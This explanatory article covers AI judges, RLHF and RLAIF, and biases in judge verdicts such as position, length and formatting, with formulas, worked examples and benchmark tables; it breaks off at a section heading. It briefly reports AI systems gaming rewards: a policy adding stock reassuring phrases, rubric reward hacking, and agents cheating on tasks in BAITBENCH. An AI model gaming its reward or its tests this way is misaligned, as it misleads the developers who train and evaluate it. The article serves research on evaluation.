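# Bias and spurious correlations from AI judges and AI-generated data

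## How AI judges, AI feedback and AI-generated data are used

An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use judges to rank models, filter training data, and supply the preferences that new models learn from. Models also write much of the training data. People once did nearly all of this work. Automating it made it cheap enough to repeat millions of times, but can also introduce errors. For example, if a judge tends to favour long answers, models that write them place higher in published rankings, and models trained on the judge's verdicts learn to write longer answers. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning a property that often accompanies good answers in the data but does not make an answer better.

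### The judging formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and it names the better answer or declares a tie. For example, if the question is why the sky is blue, and answer A gives the scattering of sunlight by air as the cause while answer B gives reflection from the sea, a competent judge returns "A". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using large language models (LLMs) as judges, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge". Its comparison prompt told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but the judges of 2023 did not reliably do so. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists pairwise comparison as the most common format, both for comparing models and for producing training feedback.

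In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Scoring is easier to scale than comparison because it takes one verdict per answer, while ten models make 45 pairs to compare on every question and a hundred models make 4,950. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when developers replace one judge model with another.

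Rubric checking splits the verdict into yes-or-no criteria. For the sky question, a rubric might list two desired properties, "names scattering as the cause" and "states that short wavelengths scatter more", and one mistake, "claims that the sky reflects the sea". Answer A would get a yes, a no and a no. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) argue that this format removes two known problems, because the judge sees only one answer, so order can't matter, and has no numerical scale to calibrate.

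Rubric criteria can still be vague. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count. Another requires "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The rubric tags both as hard rules.

Before AI judges, automatic grading mostly relied on BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They work tolerably well when good answers resemble one another, but two excellent travel articles about Hawaii may share hardly a sentence, and a false statement can differ from a true one by a single "not". Zheng and colleagues considered such measures ineffective for the open-ended questions people ask chatbots, most of which have no reference answer.

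Human graders can handle those questions, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost about $100,000 or more with human graders and less than $1,000 with a model. An AI judge can also write an explanation of its verdict on request, though the explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict.

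### From preferences to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses verdicts to change a model's behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they used it to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the base model, GPT-3, to imitate. The resulting model then generated several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers to each prompt. Every ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

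A reward model learns from these pairs. It is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, P is a probability, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to answer y. The logistic function σ turns any difference z into a number between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), averaged over all pairs, where y₁ now stands for the answer labelled as better.

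Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. The label also doesn't record why a response won, so the reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the winner, even one unrelated to quality.

In the last step the reward model takes over from the contractors. The model in training, known as the policy, generates answers to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores each answer. A policy is a probability distribution: π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Training searches for the policy π that maximises

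E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over the training prompts and the answers that the policy generates for them. The reference policy π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the same prompts and answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy moves towards answers that π₀ would rarely give. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty on this movement. The penalty is needed because r is a proxy reward, an approximation of quality that is most reliable on answers like those in its own training pairs.

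The exact solution to this objective is a policy with π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). If one answer scores d higher than another, optimal training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(d/β). With a small β, a small difference in score has a large effect.

Ouyang and colleagues optimised the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which in its standard form needs an additional network to predict the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does not need this network. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers above the mean more probable and answers below it less probable.

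Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model as well. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, replacing the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

### A model in place of the annotators

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this pipeline but has an AI model supply labels that people would otherwise provide. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the term in *Constitutional AI*. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and wanted it to handle harmful requests well without using any human labels about harm. In place of those labels, they wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles in plain English.

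In the first stage, the researchers gave the helpful assistant harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi, and it typically complied. They then prompted it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated this four times per request and fine-tuned a model to imitate the revisions.

The second stage introduced the judge, a separate "feedback model". The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful request, and the feedback model received the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle began, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two options as the label, so a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. When they let the feedback model reason in writing first,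 its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and they had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to stop the policy from learning extreme responses.

The result was 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on both sets and then used ordinary RLHF. This first RLAIF system was also an early example of reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises without a rise in true quality. After too much training, the policy added stock reassuring phrases to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

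According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Lee and colleagues at Google then extended AI labels to helpfulness and summarisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two versions of their method. In one, an AI model labels preference pairs, with reported results on a par with human labels. In the other, the model scores the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning, so no separate reward model is needed.

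Direct rewards from a judge have since become common, often in combination with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arrangement. Every training prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria, positive for desired properties and negative for mistakes. The judge gives a yes or no on each, and the reward R for an answer is

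R = (weights of desired properties present + weights of mistakes avoided) / (sum of all weights)

with minus signs ignored. Suppose the two desired properties in the sky rubric carry weights of 5 and 3, and the mistake a weight of −2. Answer A names scattering, leaves out the wavelengths and avoids the mistake, so its reward is (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. GRPO then works on these rewards as it would on a reward model's scores.

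Models usually write the rubrics too. Lambert reprints a prompt that tells a model to write 7 to 20 criteria from a science question and its reference answer, with weights of 1 to 5 for desired properties and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. In such a pipeline, one model writes the answer, another writes the criteria and a third judges whether the answer meets them. Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak, cheap judges remain a common practical choice, partly because strong ones cost much more to run.

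When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers take the reward from that program. They use judges and reward models for tasks that have no such check. The leading companies publish few details of their training methods. According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What models write for training

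Four kinds of training material now come from models.

- Prompts. A model sees a few examples and writes more like them. Of the 182,831 harmful requests in Bai and colleagues' experiment, people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the other 140,335.
- Answers. One model writes answers, and another learns to imitate them. The practice goes by the name of distillation when the first model is the stronger of the two. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, begins with about a million examples, most of them written by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.
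- Preference labels. A judge compares two answers, as in RLAIF, and its verdict goes into a reward model or straight into DPO.
- Rubrics. A model writes the criteria, prompt by prompt, for a judge to apply during training.

Lambert thinks model-written answers have largely replaced human ones for the imitation stage, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, and that the picture is more mixed for preference labels. Any of the four can introduce errors. For example, if a model writes rubrics full of items to mention, answers that mention many things will score higher, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

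### One preference pair, from verdict to policy

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and a model gives two answers with the same facts. One is two paragraphs of prose, and the other is a bulleted list with bold headings. The judge picks the list, and the pair enters the training set with the list marked as preferred.

Partway through training, the reward model scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.2. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores into a 40% chance that B wins, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.40, or about 0.91. The training step raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the reward model had already scored B three points above A, this factor would have been about 0.05.

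Training on one pair changes the reward model's scores very little. But it changes weights that the model uses for all answers, so raising B's score also slightly raises the scores of other answers that resemble B in content or formatting. If bulleted answers are preferred in thousands of pairs, the reward model may end up giving bulleted lists a fixed bonus, say half a point.

During reinforcement learning, the policy then samples four equally good answers to a question about the tides that the judge never saw. The three in prose score 1.0 and the bulleted one scores 1.5. GRPO subtracts the mean of 1.125 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.217, which gives −0.58 for each prose answer and +1.73 for the bulleted one. The update makes every word of the bulleted answer a little more probable after that prompt. Because the policy also uses the same weights for every prompt, lists become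 a little more probable after other prompts as well.

The size of the bonus hardly matters here. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, and nothing else separated the four answers, so a bonus of 0.05 would have produced exactly the same advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. The KL penalty limits the drift only loosely. For the objective in its exact form, a half-point bonus multiplies the odds of a list over equally good prose by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by 148 when β is 0.1.

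### Noise, lack of skill and bias

A judge can get a pair wrong in different ways, and the difference decides whether more data will help.

Noise is error without a pattern. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses. Developers often reduce this variation by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, to zero. The remaining noise averages out over many questions. If two models are equally good and the judge picks between them at random, each model's expected win rate is 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 questions and 0.16 points over 100,000.

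A judge lacks skill when it cannot tell which answer is right. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, the strongest judge in their study, on ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers to each question in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

A judge that guesses evenly when it does not know which answer is better does limited damage. If model B gives the better answer to 70% of questions, and the judge can recognize the better answer on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest, B's measured win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. Adding more questions will not correct the eight-point error, but it will strengthen the evidence for the correct conclusion that B is ahead.

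Bias is error that leans the same way each time. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but B always writes the longer answer, and the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. B will win about 60% of comparisons whether there are 1,000 questions or a million, and the larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure. In training, random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts and mostly cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a bias pushes it in the same direction in every batch.

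A lack of skill often leads to bias, because when a judge can't work out the answer, its guesses usually lean in one direction. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges on medical rubrics with the majority vote of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel is a stronger check, but it is not ground truth. The weakest judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, disagreed with the panel on 38.1% of criteria. On 37.1% of criteria the judge gave credit and the panel did not, and on 1.0% the reverse was true. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger judges, the two figures were 4.8% and 3.2%.

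Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Unlike most biases, it has a simple statistical remedy. Developers can randomise the order of the answers, as Zheng and colleagues suggest for large samples, so that the bias helps each model equally often and behaves like noise. This method doesn't work for length or style bias, because length and style are part of the answer.

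Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. If he is right, AI labels look better than human ones in a small trial, where noise causes most of the error, but lose some of that advantage as the dataset grows. The rule is a practitioner's generalisation with no measurement to support it, and "low-bias" is relative, since Lambert also lists wordiness and formatting habits among human annotators' biases.

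## How often judges agree with people and with known answers

The simplest way to test an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with people's preferences or with known answers to questions that can be checked. The same judge can agree with one much more often than with the other.

### MT-Bench, the first large comparison with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 also judged each pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

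On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree about 33% of the time, because there were three options. When the researchers excluded votes where either side declared a tie, the figures rose to 85% and 81%. They concluded that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

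Leaving out ties removes many of the hard cases and can hide a judge's faults. Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, GPT-3.5 83% and Claude-v1 84%, so the three judges look similar. With ties, the figures were 64%, 54% and 53%. Claude-v1's 84% covers only 1,475 of 3,062 votes, partly because its verdict often changed with the order of the answers.

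Average agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close, where random guessing would give 50%. A judge with a high average can therefore still be unreliable on close comparisons, which are mostly what developers need judges for, such as comparing two versions of one product or several answers sampled from the same policy.

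### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

Exact match is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck. Two graders who each mark 90% of answers as acceptable, without reading any of them, will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the exact match and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. We get pₑ by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products, as in the example. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two careless graders would get 0.

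The correction for chance agreement can be large. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an AI judge labelled whether model responses violated a rubric. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of labels, and kappa was 0.71. For *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each decided whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. They agreed on 86.4% of runs for one type of task, but kappa was only 0.52. Solving the formula for pₑ gives a chance agreement of 54% in the first case and 72% in the second, probably because most runs in the second received the same label.

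### Pairs with a known winner

People's preferences are a poor guide when the question is hard. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued that crowd workers often can't check a proof or a program in the time they have, and may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They built 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, using exam questions, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests with known solutions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and are similar in style, so the judge has to find the mistake.

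A judge sees each JudgeBench pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a prompt telling it to work out its own answer first. The best model tested was OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering and scored 81%. Skill at judging correlated with skill at solving the questions, of which GPT-4o solved 55% on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on these pairs but only 45% on pairs that the researchers made from its own answers, which suggests that models have particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. The design removes most differences in style and authorship between the paired answers, so a high score is not evidence that a judge isn't swayed by such differences.

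*RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests reward models on pairs of answers in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer above the worse one, which may contain a bug or a false fact. The best reward models now get nearly all of these pairs right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it sets one good answer against three bad ones, which lowers the chance score to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

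Some of these labels are less certain than "known answer" implies. Programs checked the labels for exact instructions, and people verified those for mathematics. For the quarter of the prompts that test factual accuracy, the labels came from two language models that had to agree, and the researchers only spot-checked them. A judge is therefore scored as correct when it makes the same mistakes as those two models.

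The highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. In February, *Open Rubric System* (2026) reported 90.7%, and 91.6% on JudgeBench, for a judge that writes new criteria for each pair after seeing both answers. Small judges still score much lower on JudgeBench. In October, Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, measured 76.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and 61.5% for Qwen3-32B. He also found that always picking the longest answer scored slightly below chance on both benchmarks, so a judge can't do well on either just by favouring length.

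### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The widest comparison is *Reliability without Validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench and collected about 541,000 judgments. Every judge had the same pairwise prompt and a temperature of zero. The table shows some of their results. "Match" means exact match, excluding ties.

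| Judge | MT-Bench match | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench match | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 0.834 |
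| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 0.798 |

Kappa scores for the 21 judges span a range of 0.135 on MT-Bench and 0.604 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B matches people's preferences about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but it picks the wrong answer on a third of the JudgeBench pairs for which it names a winner.

The ranking changes a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench. The largest shift is 14 places according to the paper's abstract and 15 according to its appendix. The individual kappas support 15, since only one judge did worse than Llama on JudgeBench. But ranks exaggerate the instability, because the judges in fifth and seventeenth place on MT-Bench differ by only 0.035 in kappa. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.015, and probably more, since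 the pairs all come from the same 80 questions. Much of the order on MT-Bench could therefore be noise, but the gaps on JudgeBench are too large to explain that way.

Norman and colleagues switched off or minimised the judges' written reasoning to keep the comparison even, which may understate what some judges can do. In Tan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini scored 71% on JudgeBench at low reasoning effort and 81% at high.

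JudgeBench can no longer separate the best judges. The difference between 96.4% and 95.6% is about three pairs, and recent models may have been trained on some of the questions. Strong judges still differ on less familiar tasks. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, compared judges on 131 decisions with provisionally settled answers. GPT-5.6 Terra matched 113 of them, and the best Gemini set-up matched 86. Agreement can also depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's pass or fail grades agreed with those of human graders at a kappa of 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.40 on AI-written ones. With only 30 human-written and 15 AI-written solutions, the difference could be due to chance.

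### Ties, not only chance

Norman and colleagues found a gap of 34 to 41 points between exact match and kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. They attribute it to chance agreement, and say that with three balanced labels an exact match of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The kappa formula gives a higher value. With three balanced labels, chance agreement (pₑ) is 1/3, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 84.9% gives a kappa of 0.77. With two balanced labels, it gives 0.70. The reported kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%. With two labels, that means the judge and the people each chose the same one of the two labels about 81% of the time.

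The exact match leaves out ties, while the kappa treats "A", "B" and "tie" as three labels. If the labels are about equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement with ties included. Zheng and colleagues found a similar drop in 2023, when GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% without ties to 66% with them. So about half of Gemini's 34-point gap between exact match and kappa comes from including ties, and half from correcting for chance.

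RewardBench offers a check, because every pair there has a winner. GPT-5.4 has an exact match of 94.0% on it, which with two balanced labels predicts a kappa of 0.88, and the reported value is 0.879. Chance agreement therefore explains the whole gap between exact match and kappa. The same is true for Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, where the formula predicts 0.290 and the reported value is 0.289. But Gemini 3.1 Pro has a kappa of 0.841 on JudgeBench, where the formula predicts 0.93. This puts it behind Claude Opus 4.6 even though its exact match is higher. The most likely reason is that Gemini sometimes declared a tie, which exact match ignores and kappa counts as a disagreement. If so, which of the two is the better judge depends on whether declaring a tie is an error.

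Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, and that studies should report kappa. Studies should also state how often the judge and the people declared ties, and compute raw agreement and kappa on the same items.

### Repeating a verdict

Norman and colleagues ran seventeen of the judges on the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times. They measured how well each judge's verdicts matched across repeats using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The average was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, so verdicts are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero.

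They also swapped the order of the answers and counted how often the verdict changed. The average rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from nearly 4% to about 2%. Order apparently affects a judge less when it can tell which answer is right.

A judge can be highly repeatable without being accurate. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable but have no skill. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, with an alpha of 0.98 on JudgeBench, but it was right on only 64.5% of the JudgeBench pairs where it named a winner, and it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

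### Human disagreement as a ceiling

A kappa of 0.51 is close to the agreement between people on MT-Bench. The 63% agreement between two people in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if the three labels were equally common. This probably helps explain why the 21 judges have similar scores on MT-Bench, since a better judge can't score much higher when the labels vary so much from person to person.

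A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured how often the majority vote agreed with individual people, since no judge can do better on the same votes. The majority agreed with individuals 81% of the time with ties included and 90% without them. GPT-4 had reached the level of a typical person, but its agreement was well below the majority's, at 66% with ties and 85% without.

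People agree with each other more when the question is narrower, so a judge can also agree with them more. In the *EUDAIMONIA* test, two people agreed on 88.9% of labels, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge's kappa was close, at 0.71.

Some disagreement over which answer is better is about which qualities matter most. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked seven people to compare answers in 23 cases, nearly all chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. Pairs of people agreed on the better answer 62.1% of the time, but they agreed 92.3% of the time on narrower questions, such as which answer was more specific. The researchers then took 21 AI judges' verdicts on 87 such attributes and used each dataset's labels to learn how much weight to give each attribute. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% without changing the judges. The right weights depend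 on whose labels the judge has to match. The wordier answer tends to be preferred in the Nectar dataset but rejected in PPE Best-of-K. Adding more judges doesn't correct the weights. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges matched people's labels only about half the time, and a single small judge trained on human preferences did better.

People's labels also contain mistakes. When labellers in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed their own error, or the explanation may have persuaded them to abandon a correct answer, and the study doesn't show which.

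If people's mistakes follow a pattern, a judge that makes the same mistakes can agree with them more often than an unbiased judge does. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer will agree with them on 70% of such pairs, compared with 50% for a judge with no preference for length.

Two judges can also agree with each other but disagree with people. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* gave the same verdict on 93.6% of all runs. The researchers had people label 31 runs, most of them chosen to be difficult. The judges had agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human label differed from their verdict on five of the 23.

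## Experiments that change only the order, length or format of an answer

An experiment can test whether a feature affects a judge's verdicts by changing only that feature, leaving the content alone and repeating the comparison. Any systematic shift in the verdicts must then come from that feature. Agreement with people can't show why a judge prefers an answer, because several features differ at once in most real pairs. The longer answer often has more headings and may also be more complete, so a judge that rewards length will mostly give the same verdicts as one that rewards completeness.

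*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tests of this kind to check six judges from 2024 for twelve biases. In one example, two answers correctly calculate the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1) as 11. To test whether citations sway the judge, a model adds a reference to an invented book on basic arithmetic at the end of the second answer. To test for verbosity bias, the model lengthens the second answer without adding information. A judge that preferred the first answer originally should still prefer it after either edit.

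Judges change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Ye and colleagues also repeated the original comparison as a control. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict on 95% of pairs when the prompt is repeated and on 88% after the edit. The edit then accounts for only about seven of the 12 percentage points of change.

An edit can also change more than the researchers intended. The lengthened dot-product answer contains the phrase "ya know?", so a judge might mark it down for slang rather than length. Swapping the order of two answers avoids this problem because it leaves both texts unchanged.

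### Measuring the effect of order

Researchers mainly use three measures of position bias, all of which require judging each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, and position consistency is the share on which it stays the same. The third measure is |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is the share of verdicts that go to the answer in the first position. It is 0 for a judge that favors neither position and 0.5 for a judge that always picks the first answer.

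Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 20 verdicts with no ties. On six pairs it picks the same answer both times, and on the other four it picks whichever answer comes first. Its flip rate is 40% and its position consistency is 60%. The first position wins one verdict from each consistent pair and two from each flipped pair, so it wins 6 + 8 = 14 of the 20 verdicts, or 70%, and |P(A) − 0.5| is 0.20.

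Another judge might also flip on four pairs, but favour the first position on two and the second position on the other two. The first position then wins 6 + 4 = 10 of the 20 verdicts, so |P(A) − 0.5| is 0, even though order decided as many pairs as before. In general, if f of n pairs flip towards the first position and s flip towards the second, the flip rate is (f + s)/n and |P(A) − 0.5| is |f − s|/(2n). Without ties, |P(A) − 0.5| is at most half the flip rate.

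### How often order changes the verdict

Norman and colleagues measured |P(A) − 0.5| on MT-Bench for all 21 judges. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, and the table shows eight of these.

| Judge | Distance of P(A) from 0.5 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% |
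| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flip almost equally often, but MiniMax's flips go in both directions and nearly cancel out. Some of them are probably noise, since MiniMax was the least repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench even when the order stayed the same.

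The values in the first column seem inconsistent with its definition. By that definition, no value should exceed half the judge's flip rate, but five of the eight do, and Qwen 3 8B's slightly exceeds its whole flip rate. Ties may explain this. If a judge has no preference for either position but declares a tie on 10% of comparisons, the first answer wins 45% of the time and the measure is 0.05 instead of 0. The reported values may also be on a scale twice as large as the stated one. In either case, the flip rate is the better guide to how often order matters.

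Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three judges designed to reason at length (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2) would all score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This result is little evidence of whether reasoning reduces order effects, because they had switched off or minimised reasoning in all three.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study devoted to order, but it covers older judges. It collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, position consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most judges repeated their verdicts more than 85% of the time when the order stayed the same, so noise explains only part of the changed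 verdicts.

The direction of a judge's position bias varied between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench but favoured the second on DevBench. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second position on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. A correction fitted on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

Flip rates also depend on how the test is set up. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on about 20% of MT-Bench pairs in Shi and colleagues' study but on only 7.7% in Norman and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues did not allow ties on MT-Bench, so judges had to pick a winner even for pairs they might otherwise have called equal. They also used a higher temperature and different pairs of answers. Adding a third answer to the prompt lowered consistency from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

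Other tests underestimate order effects. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a separate paper with the same main title, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as judges between April and June 2025. Each judge compared 50 pairs of identical answers. The preference for either position was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Soumik concluded that position bias was now negligible.

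But a judge may declare a tie because it recognises that two texts are identical, so this test doesn't show how it handles answers that differ. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, Soumik also ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 13%, so order was changing many of their verdicts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found the same contrast in newer judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash declared a tie on every identical pair, but order affected their verdicts when one answer had citations.

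### Why close pairs flip more often

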